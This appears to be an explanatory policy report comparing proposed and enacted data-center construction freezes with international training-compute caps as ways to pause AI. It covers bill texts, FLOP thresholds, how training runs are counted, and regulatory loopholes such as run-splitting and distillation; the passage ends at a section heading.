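# Construction Freezes and Training-Compute Caps as Ways to Pause AI

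## What are a construction freeze and a training-compute cap, and how could either pause AI?

A construction freeze and a training-compute cap are two kinds of law that researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed as ways to pause AI, which here means deliberately halting or slowing work to make the most capable AI systems more capable. A construction freeze bans building data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, and usually bans expanding or upgrading them too. It may apply to every data center above a certain size or only to certain kinds. A training-compute cap doesn't restrict construction, but limits the total computation ("compute") that anyone may use to train a single AI model. The US Congress has enacted neither, but more than 100 American communities had adopted local construction freezes by March 2026, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI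 Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

### What the computers do, and how to count it

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a list of hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and training is the computation that sets them. In the first stage, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. Post-training is further training of an existing model. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, such as fixing a software bug, and the program adjusts the numbers according to how the attempts score. Inference is the computation that runs when somebody uses the model. It leaves the numbers unchanged and produces an answer, or a long series of actions if the model is working as an agent. The same chips can do all of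 this, which is much of the reason the two laws are hard to compare.

A FLOP, the unit of computation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed, so FLOP and FLOP/s are related in the same way as miles and miles per hour. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip, is rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s. A person doing one sum a second would need 31 million years to match one second of its work. Researchers convert other chips into H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

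Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and have written an unusually full design for a cap. Here is how long that half-million dollars' worth of chips would need for jobs of various sizes, at full rated speed (which real training runs do not reach):

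| Job | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One answer of a few hundred words (inference) | 10^14 | 6 thousandths of a second |
| Largest training run that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored | 10^22 | 1 week |
| Largest post-training run they would normally allow | 10^23 | 10 weeks |
| Largest training run they would normally allow | 10^24 | 2 years |
| Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 8 years |

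The inference figure is a rough estimate. It assumes that a model uses 100 billion of its internal numbers (parameters) for each word fragment, with two operations per number, and that an answer is 500 fragments long. One answer then takes only about 10^14 FLOP, but ten billion answers take as much computation as a training run of 10^24 FLOP. A billion people asking ten questions each would reach that total.

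Developers train frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, on thousands of chips working together, because training on only a few would take years. That many chips need a large building and a great deal of electricity. A facility's power capacity, measured in megawatts, is the most electricity it can draw at once. An electric kettle uses about 1.5 kilowatts, so a 20-megawatt data center at full capacity uses as much power as about 13,000 kettles. Megawatts measure a rate, as FLOP/s do. An official can use a site's power capacity to estimate how much computing it could do in a day, but not to determine what the computing is for.

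### How each law is supposed to slow AI

A construction freeze works by limiting the supply of computation. Without new buildings and power connections, operators run out of places to plug in more chips, so developers have to train smaller models, run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers than they had planned. A freeze doesn't single out training. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), proposed in the U.S. Senate by Sanders, an independent from Vermont, covers sites for the "development or operation" of AI models at scale. That includes data centers that would only answer customers' questions as well as those that would train the next frontier model.

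A construction freeze would also take time to slow AI training. Existing data centers would keep running, and a developer whose next training run fits inside them could start it the day after the freeze begins. Chip owners would decide which uses get less computing power. A company that had been using half its chips for training and half for customers could double its training computation by turning the customers away. Few companies would go that far, because they would lose the revenue, but a freeze does not forbid it. Operators could even put faster chips into existing data centers, which Sanders's bill would prevent by banning upgrades as well as construction.

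A training-compute cap restricts how chips that are already running can be used for training. The law sets the maximum number of FLOP anyone may use to train a model, so the largest new models stop getting larger. People can keep using existing models, and companies can keep building data centers. If inspectors can enforce the cap, it limits training from the first day, because it doesn't depend on a shortage of computing power.

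A training-compute cap needs a firm link between training computation and capability, and the historical evidence for that link is good. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite a 1.5-billion-fold increase over fourteen years in the computation used to train the top models, or about 4.5-fold a year. Many of the field's best-known advances accompanied that increase. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they settle for limiting the number of training operations (FLOP) because a developer can estimate it in advance, whereas nobody can predict a model's capabilities with confidence before training it.

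But algorithms have been improving as well as computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given level of capability three-fold each year. On that average, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with less than 10^24 FLOP about fifteen months after its release. Combining the averages for algorithms and computation, effective computation has been growing about 13-fold a year. If a law stopped all growth in computation, the three-fold growth from algorithms would remain, which is about two-fifths of the old pace when measured in doublings. This estimate is rough, since the averages cover different periods and researchers need chips to find better algorithms. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that either law would stop progress completely if it only set a fixed limit. Progress in algorithms can also jump. The transformer, the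 design underlying nearly all current language models, provided about two years' worth of algorithmic progress at once. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict certain AI research as well as training, which is much more intrusive.

The case for regulating training while leaving inference mostly free depends on governments stopping development before anyone has trained a dangerous model, so that the models left in use are safe enough to keep using. By the same reasoning, if a model already exists that could cause a catastrophe when run, or could do a substantial part of AI research by itself, governments would have to control inference too.

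### From an open letter to two bills

The cap grew out of *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They wanted the pause to be "verifiable" but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, did not explain how anyone would verify it. They also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". A few days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) said that most researchers considered total training computation a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. People could keep using the systems already on the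 market.

The laboratories did not pause. In November of that year, Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, wrote the threshold into a draft treaty that would ban systems above 10^24 FLOP and set up a yearly conference to revise the figure as algorithms improved. More drafts followed in 2025, including those by Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, and by Scher and colleagues. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, found disagreement over whether a threshold should cover only a model's initial training or also its post-training and inference.

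That autumn the Future of Life Institute called for a ban without specifying a mechanism. Its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence seeks a prohibition on AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement on October 22. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the initial signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. That group seems unlikely to have agreed on a FLOP limit or a ban on data centers, and the statement required neither.

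Sanders introduced the data center bill in Congress on March 25, 2026, and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York joined him in announcing it. Its findings quote both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. The 2023 signers wanted to stop the training of a few giant models and said they did not mean AI development in general, but Sanders uses their alarm to justify stopping data center construction. He and the other sponsors focus on data centers because they want more than safe AI. They also want workers to share in AI's gains, household electricity bills to stay down and the environment to be protected, and a data center affects all of these in a way that a training run does not. By the sponsors' count, twelve states were considering their own freezes that spring. A House version followed on June 24, with Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and Terri Sewell of Alabama among the names on the U.S.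 House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

Support for the cap has come mainly from AI safety researchers, whose motive is narrower. They fear that people will lose control of a superintelligence, and they want to prevent that without taking away the AI that people already use. Scher and colleagues admit that under their version, people would still miss out on useful capabilities and the United States would give up its lead in AI. They also wrote in November 2025 that the political will for it did not exist.

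In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing "automated AI development", in which AI systems themselves do the research. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had officially endorsed the letter. The number of signers soon passed 1,300, and they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone and that the means of slowing everyone together are missing, but they did not yet ask anyone to pause.

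The letter endorses neither a freeze nor a cap, but it is relevant to the design of both. According to the signers, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, the condition under which Scher and colleagues left inference unrestricted may not hold for much longer. Automated research consists largely of inference and many small experiments, so a limit on the size of each training run would restrict little of it. A construction freeze would eventually constrain it, along with all other uses of AI compute.

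In September, Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a different sort of bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has its rules in place, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Their summary defines superintelligence by what a system can do and gives no limit in FLOP or megawatts. It doesn't specify how to carry out the pause, and the agency's staff would presumably need something they could measure. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, backed the bill. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, with President Trump resisting calls for more oversight.

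### Five tests

Five tests show how a construction freeze and a training-compute cap differ as ways to pause AI. Targeting is how closely what the law stops matches what its backers fear; a ban that delayed a hospital's new server hall while a frontier training run went ahead would do badly. The second test is the law's thresholds, in megawatts or FLOP, which decide which projects it covers. A good threshold tracks danger closely and doesn't go out of date within a year or two. Observability is whether outsiders can tell that people are obeying, a question the 2023 signers left open. Anyone can photograph a building site, but from the street a training run may look the same as a data center's other work. Release is what has to happen before the restriction ends, and whether AI would be any safer when it did. Durability is the law's chance of lasting until then, despite elections, lobbying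 and steadily improving algorithms.

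## What exactly would a construction freeze forbid?

The most far-reaching freeze yet drafted is Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214 and H.R. 9442). It would apply nationwide and has no exemptions. State and local freezes are milder. Most pause permits for very large data centers, whether or not they are used for AI.

### Two ways to count as an AI data center

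The U.S. Senate text begins with a site. An "artificial intelligence data center" consists of all the buildings, equipment and other stationary items, "such as server racks", on a single site or on connected sites under common control. A developer therefore couldn't escape by dividing a campus among subsidiaries. The freeze applies to such a site if it meets either of two rules:

- **Use rule:** someone uses the site to develop or operate AI models "at scale".
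- **Hardware rule:** the site has a power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, and it can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

Only the hardware rule contains numbers. The use rule has no minimum size, and the bill doesn't define "at scale" or "artificial intelligence models". It also doesn't require any agency to define them, so judges would probably have to.

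The 20-megawatt threshold is therefore only part of one of the bill's two rules for which data centers it covers. Troutman's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), a law firm article, describes the bill as a halt on data centers with a demand of 20 megawatts or more. That description leaves out smaller AI sites, which the use rule covers. It also includes large sites with neither high-power racks nor liquid cooling, which the bill would cover only if they ran AI at scale. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, gives both rules.

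The hardware rule lets an inspector recognize AI hardware from the wiring and plumbing, without knowing what the computers are calculating. A server rack is a cabinet of computers, and 20 kilowatts is roughly what two servers with eight H100s each need. Racks of ordinary web and storage servers typically draw less than 10 kilowatts, and fans can cool them. AI chips produce so much heat in so little space that operators increasingly cool them with liquid. But builders can easily design around a rule like this, for instance by building to 19 megawatts, and the use rule closes that gap.

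The use rule refers to sites that "are used" for AI, which, read literally, excludes unfinished buildings. A court would probably read the words to include intended use, because otherwise the rule could hardly stop a new building. S.9144, an earlier New York State Senate bill, describes a site in nearly identical terms but avoids this problem by covering data centers "designed or intended" for data processing.

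The text of the House version that Ocasio-Cortez released in June has the same definition, ban and export clause as the U.S. Senate bill, word for word. Her office's press release, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is less exact. It describes a ban on building new data centers and on the "expansion" of existing ones, but both bills ban "upgrading", which would also cover installing faster chips in the same building.

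### Building sites, upgrades and exports

Under the bill, construction and upgrading may not "commence or proceed" until Congress passes a set of laws on AI and ends the freeze. The word "proceed" means contractors would have to stop work on half-built data centers the day the bill became law, even if the owner held every permit and had spent billions of dollars. The bill makes no exception for hospitals, universities or projects close to completion.

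Owners of existing data centers could do little to improve them. The definition includes equipment and server racks as well as buildings, so filling an empty hall with new racks would very likely count as construction or upgrading. Developers could keep improving their algorithms on the machines they already had, because software is not a stationary item.

The bill would also require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of computing hardware for use in AI data centers, or for training or deploying AI models at scale, unless the receiving country had laws comparable to the ones that would end the freeze in the United States. The hardware includes all semiconductors and anything that contains an integrated circuit, such as computers, networking equipment and storage systems. The ban would also cover resale from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. It would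 stop companies from exporting American hardware that they could no longer install at home.

In practice, the export ban would be close to worldwide at first. To be exempt, a country would need laws comparable to a range of requirements, from government approval of AI products to union jobs at data centers, and it is hard to think of a country that has them all. The export ban could also outlast the freeze because it has no end date. Once Congress ended the freeze, American construction could resume, but the ban would still apply to every country without comparable laws. The definition of an AI data center applies only to the section that contains the freeze, so the term is undefined in the export section, though a court would probably give it the same meaning.

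### Four sites under the federal bill

**A 15-megawatt AI cluster** could hold roughly 10,000 H100s, at about 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and networking. At full rated speed, they could repeat the computation behind DeepSeek-R1 in under five days. The site is too small for the hardware rule, but 10,000 AI chips surely amount to AI "at scale", so the use rule should stop it. It is much less clear whether the use rule would stop a site with 1,000 chips. A startup or university laboratory planning such a site would have to guess what a judge would decide.

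**A 100-megawatt conventional cloud site.** Suppose the racks are air-cooled and draw 8 kilowatts each. The site has five times the hardware rule's power threshold, but the rule doesn't apply without high-power racks or liquid cooling. The owner could build it to host websites and company databases. However, cloud customers also run AI models, and the use rule isn't limited to sites used *primarily* for AI. One hall of AI servers could bring the entire campus under the freeze, including halls that only store files. On a literal reading of the hardware rule, even one rack with a 20-kilowatt supply might be enough. To continue expanding, the owner would have to keep large-scale AI work and high-power equipment off the site.

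A university could not build **a 30-megawatt supercomputer with liquid cooling**, because the machine fits the hardware rule. This would be true even if climate scientists had reserved all of its time and nobody planned to train a language model on it. This is the clearest case of poor targeting in the bill. An exemption for scientific computing would fix it, but somebody would then have to check that the scientists weren't training a frontier model.

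**New chips in an existing hall.** Suppose an operator wants to replace thousands of H100s with a newer model without adding floor space or power. If the hall is part of an AI data center, this is an upgrade in the ordinary sense of the word, so the freeze forbids it. The ban on upgrades is arguably the bill's most valuable provision for slowing AI, because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. Replacing a broken H100 with an identical one looks like a repair, which the bill doesn't mention. But manufacturers stop making old chips, and the bill doesn't address what an operator may do when the only available replacement is faster than the chip that failed.

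### State and local freezes

State legislators and county councils have mostly been worried about electricity bills, water and the grid, and they have worked through the permits that a data center needs. S&P Global (2026) reported a count by the Bipartisan Policy Center of 54 local moratoriums in late July, well below the figure of more than 100 that Sanders's office had given in March. The two counts presumably include different kinds of measure. These are some of the main designs:

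| Freeze | Status in early December 2026 | Threshold | Length | Exemptions and projects under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, LD 307 | Vetoed in April | 20 MW | To November 2027 | No exemptions; unfinished projects get no further permits |
| New York, S.9144 | Gave way to the one-year act | 20 MW | At least 3 years and 90 days | Covers only sites meant primarily for data services; no new state or local permits |
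| New York, one-year act | Passed in June, still unsigned | 20 MW | 1 year | Exempts public research institutions and sites where construction has begun |
| New York, Executive Order 62 | In force since July | 50 MW | Until the state finishes an environmental study | Exempts manufacturing, research, education and medical care; projects with complete state applications proceed |
| Vermont, S.205 | Stuck in committee | Over 100 MW of new load for AI | To July 2030 | Covers only AI; unfinished sites may not open |
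| Montgomery County, Maryland | Adopted | 25 MW | 18 months | Projects with building permits proceed |
| Groton, Connecticut | Adopted | 5,000 square feet, later 12,500 | 1 year, then a ban | Smaller data centers proceed |

Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have barred towns and state agencies from issuing permits for the development, construction or operation of any data center with a load of 20 megawatts or more. A rival version, Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, would have let the state's utilities commission exempt a project already under way if the developer had secured the site and a source of power and could show that financing was within reach, and if the project would not materially raise other customers' costs. The bill that reached Gov. Janet Mills had no such exemption, and she vetoed it over a $550 million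 project in Jay, according to her veto letter (Maine governor's office, 2026).

Other places have set the cutoff at different stages of a project. Montgomery County exempts developers who already have building permits. Troutman describes how officials in Oldham County, Kentucky, removed an exemption for pending applications from their draft, and a developer who had already applied to build a 100-megawatt site gave up. Urwin (2026) reported in *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* that a Virginia bill would stop new applications until July 2028 or until utilities had met all pending requests to connect data centers to the grid. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, so a freeze that lets the existing queue go ahead could permit years of growth.

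Vermont's *S.205* (2026) is the only bill in the table that singles out AI. It would forbid anyone to prepare a site for, build or operate a data center that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI work, including training and inference. A company could still build a 90-megawatt AI site, which would hold about 60,000 H100s by the same rough estimate as before. According to the Vermont Legislature, the bill has not moved since senators sent it to the Finance Committee in January, and lawmakers instead passed H.727, a set of rules for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, which was also vetoed.

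The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* reports that the town of Groton limited data centers by floor area, pausing those larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and then banning those above 12,500. Floor area is easy to check but is a poor measure of computing power. A 12,500-square-foot building that held 200 racks would draw 2 megawatts at 10 kilowatts per rack, but could draw more than 20 megawatts with the newest AI racks, which can draw over 100 kilowatts each. A local freeze also does little to limit computing elsewhere. AI Now cites a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis.

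New York has the only statewide freeze in force, though it isn't the one its legislature passed. S.9144 would have stopped new state and local permits for at least three years and ninety days, according to Nixon Peabody's *New York State proposes sweeping data center moratorium and regulatory review* (2026). A one-year bill replaced it, which Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie described as a compromise, according to King's *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). That bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026), stops only the permits that the state's environmental department issues. It allows up to eighteen months for a final report on data centers' environmental impact, so the one-year pause could end before the report is ready.

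The legislature passed that act on June 4, but Gov. Kathy Hochul didn't sign it. On July 14 she issued Executive Order 62, which raises the threshold from 20 to 50 megawatts and pauses only the environmental permits that leave officials some discretion. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported a delay of up to one year, but Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline and lasts until the state completes its environmental study. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026) reported that, as of December 2, the act had not yet reached Hochul and its supporters were rallying for her signature.

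Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that they consider whether they can restructure a project to stay below the state's higher threshold of 50 megawatts or qualify for an exemption. In Orangetown, DataBank wants to add 15 megawatts to its data center. Its lawyer told RCBizJournal that the order doesn't apply because both phases together fall below 50 megawatts. The town's planning board has demanded a deeper environmental review anyway, as local officials remain free to do. The federal bill would also count both phases together, but its coverage would depend on whether they exceeded 20 megawatts, what kind of racks and cooling they had, and whether anyone used them for AI at scale.

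Hochul's order and the federal bill would have opposite effects at all four test sites. The order does not cover the 15-megawatt AI cluster, which is too small, and it exempts the university supercomputer. It would delay the 100-megawatt cloud site if the developer needed a discretionary state permit, because it does not distinguish AI from other computing. An operator who replaces old chips with faster ones normally needs no new environmental permit, so AI computing in New York could keep growing throughout the pause.

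## What exactly would a training-compute cap forbid?

The draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid training a new AI model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or further training an existing one with more than 10^23 FLOP. Smaller runs, down to 10^22 FLOP, would need permission. Other proposed caps are 10 to 1,000 times higher. The FLOP thresholds now in European, Californian and New York law don't forbid any training.

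### The four numbers in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote the agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. An international office, the Coalition Technical Body, would apply these thresholds:

| Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a registered, monitored facility |
| 10^22 FLOP | Training needs approval in advance |
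| 10^23 FLOP | Post-training is illegal |
| 10^24 FLOP | All training is illegal |

Nobody knows how much training it takes to make a model dangerous, so Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP as a cautious limit. It is a little below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. They didn't expect models trained within the limit to be dangerous with the algorithms of that time, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels. It required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, whereas the AI agreement wouldn't require anyone to delete a model.

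The draft sets a lower limit for post-training because those models already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments could hardly stop people from running their copies, but they could stop a large effort to improve the models. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

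The threshold of 10^22 FLOP is too high for hobbyists to reach by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. Above it, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve a run, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could also test the finished models. If models trained with 10^23 FLOP began to match older ones trained with 10^24, its staff could notice and lower the limits.

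The chip threshold is meant to slow cheating, since 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A lower threshold would slow it further, but Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would already struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100 chips. An office could keep two standard servers with eight H100s each, but a third in the same building would put the owner over the limit. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and say that the threshold might have to drop from 16 chips to 8.

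### What stays legal, and who gets an exemption

Under a training-compute cap, people could still run existing models, prompt them in new ways and build agents around them, because none of this changes a model's parameters. Manufacturers could keep making AI chips if inspectors could track the chips into registered facilities. The United States and China could also jointly limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, which would have some of the effect of a construction freeze.

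The draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for spreading training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips or how to manufacture them. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to monitor. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as drug discovery, climate modeling or robotics, as long as they didn't advance general abilities.

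For training itself, the technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considered safe. Exempt runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, but the United States or China could veto any exemption.

The draft has no general exemption for science, but much scientific computing wouldn't need one. A climate simulation doesn't train a model, however many FLOP it takes. So the university supercomputer that Sanders's bill would stop could be built under the cap as a registered facility. A biologist who wanted to train a very large model of proteins would have to apply for an exemption. Some safety researchers would be in a harder position, because the exemption mentions evaluations (tests of a model), but a researcher looking for a safer way to *train* general-purpose models might also find a way to make them more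 capable, which the draft restricts.

### Higher caps, and what a speed limit adds

Andrea Miotti, whose 2023 draft treaty set a limit of 10^24 FLOP, had moved to 10^27 by 2025 in *A Narrow Path*, a plan written with colleagues. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, chose the same figure that year in *Keep the Future Human*. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare both with the other caps. The speeds are in FLOP/s:

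| Proposal | Total FLOP banned above | License or monitoring above | Speed banned above | Speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | No limit | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | No limit | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

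The limit in the second row looks firmer here than in the original paper, although Koopmanschap helped write both. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as an example of an "initial ceiling" above which a run would get more scrutiny. They would have an expert panel revise the limit regularly, using a broad set of capability tests. The panel could lower it when a model reached a given score with less computation than earlier models had needed.

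Frontier developers rarely publish how much computation they use. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs have kept growing at the long-run average of 4.5-fold a year, they would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. On this rough projection, all four caps would now stop the next frontier model. The two caps at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed Grok 4, but they would now return the largest runs to their size of about a year ago. The 10^24 FLOP cap is about 4,000 times lower than the projected figure, and developers first passed that level around 2022. But a model trained within that cap today would be much better than the models of 2022, because algorithms have improved.

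Aguirre's proposal and *A Narrow Path*, from Miotti's group, add speed limits, which restrict how fast a developer may compute. If the law limited only total compute, a company with a million H100s could complete an illegal run of 10^27 FLOP in under two weeks, perhaps before inspectors noticed. At Aguirre's limit, equal to about 100,000 H100s, the same run would take almost four months. At the limit in *A Narrow Path*, equal to about 10,000 H100s, it would take more than three years. Inspectors could also count chips to check compliance with a speed limit before any training began.

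A speed limit can't replace a limit on the total, because a developer could exceed any total by training for long enough. Chips also run at the same speed whatever they are doing, so a speed limit on a whole cluster would restrict even companies that run models for customers and don't train them. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting speed only outside monitored facilities.

### Counting a training run

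In a "dense" model, every parameter takes part in processing every token, or word fragment, and the usual estimate for the first stage of training is:

**FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024 fall on both sides of the 10^24 limit. Meta trained each on about 15 trillion tokens:

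- **8 billion parameters:** 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer could train a new model of this size with the inspectors' approval.
- **70 billion parameters:** 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is six times the limit, so a new model like it would be illegal.

A developer could still train a new 70-billion-parameter model on only 2.4 trillion tokens, though it would be worse than Meta's.

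Many recent models aren't dense, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. Putting 37 billion parameters and the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens into the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to Scher and colleagues' figure. Using all 671 billion would give a total 18 times too high.

Developers can also speed up training by using less precise numbers, for instance with 8 bits instead of 16. The draft agreement counts the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't lower a run's count.

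The compute used in reinforcement learning is harder to count, because the model writes many attempts before it learns from them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning takes about six. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, which seems to include the writing. If so, the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token to make and learn from about 2.5 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each. That is enough for a good deal of useful training.

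### When several runs make one model

The formula measures a single training run, but developers can build a model out of several runs or use one model to improve another. The proposals handle this differently, and some leave large gaps.

If a company wanted to improve **a model older than the agreement**, Scher and colleagues would allow up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training, however much computation the original took. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe hardware that would attach a "receipt" to each step of a calculation, so that inspectors could add up all the computation since the model's random starting values. If a ceiling applied to that total, a company couldn't further train a model already above it, even to fix a safety problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would instead require a license for any modification that makes a model more capable, with no FLOP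 figure. Regulators would then have to measure capability, which a FLOP limit is supposed to make unnecessary. Koopmanschap and Barten list no separate post-training limit for Aguirre's proposal.

**Splitting a project into several runs** could get around the draft agreement's limit, because its definitions don't say when two runs count as one. A developer could plan ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model, each within the limit, and reach nearly ten times the limit. The inspectors could refuse to approve them. But runs below 10^22 FLOP wouldn't need approval, and a hundred of those could add up to almost as much. On 16 H100s this would take nearly two years, so the chip threshold does much to limit this tactic. In a large registered data center it could take hours, and monitors would have to recognize the small runs as parts of one project. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge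 the same weakness in limits built into individual chips. Adding up the receipts for the finished model would solve the problem if hardware that could produce them existed.

**Merging** is a trick that takes less computation. A developer trains two copies of a model on different tasks and averages their parameters, which can produce one model with some of the skills of both. The averaging takes very little computation and may not count as training, because it involves no learning. If each copy had received 9 × 10^22 FLOP of post-training, the merged model would incorporate nearly twice the legal amount. Inspectors would be able to detect this from the receipts too, provided that they added up the FLOP from both branches.

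**Synthetic data** is text that one model generates for training another. Generating it is inference, so it wouldn't count toward the limit under the draft agreement's definition. Suppose a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token generates a trillion tokens, and a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and training on it takes about 5 × 10^22. Only the training, about a fifth of the total, would count. Inspectors would see the data before approving a run of this size, and they could refuse if the method wasn't on the approved list.

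**Distillation** goes further by training a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model benefits from all the computation that went into the large one, but the draft has no rule for counting it. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of R1, its much larger reasoning model. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and programming. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them twice, the training took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. That much training would take about two days on 16 H100s, and the draft agreement would let anyone do it without permission.

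Distillation is probably the most serious of these cases. It mainly passes on an existing model's abilities, so it wouldn't necessarily produce a more capable model than any before. But it would let those abilities run on cheaper hardware, and the best models available to copy are far stronger now than when Scher and colleagues wrote their draft. The head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency. After 30 days, the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change.

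### FLOP thresholds in current law

Existing laws use FLOP thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then has to assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 FLOP and require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A company that fulfills these duties may train a model of any size. S. 2938, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would define an "advanced" system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes bills. Congress could later replace that definition by approving a rule from the Secretary of Energy.

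These laws settle some of the counting questions that the proposed caps leave open. The AI Act's introductory text counts the generation of synthetic data as well as training and fine-tuning. California's law adds a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million, although DeepSeek's small model would have cost far less than that. A treaty could borrow all of these rules. They would matter more in a cap, because a developer who miscounted would have trained an illegal model and not just missed a filing.

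### The September bill has a number after all

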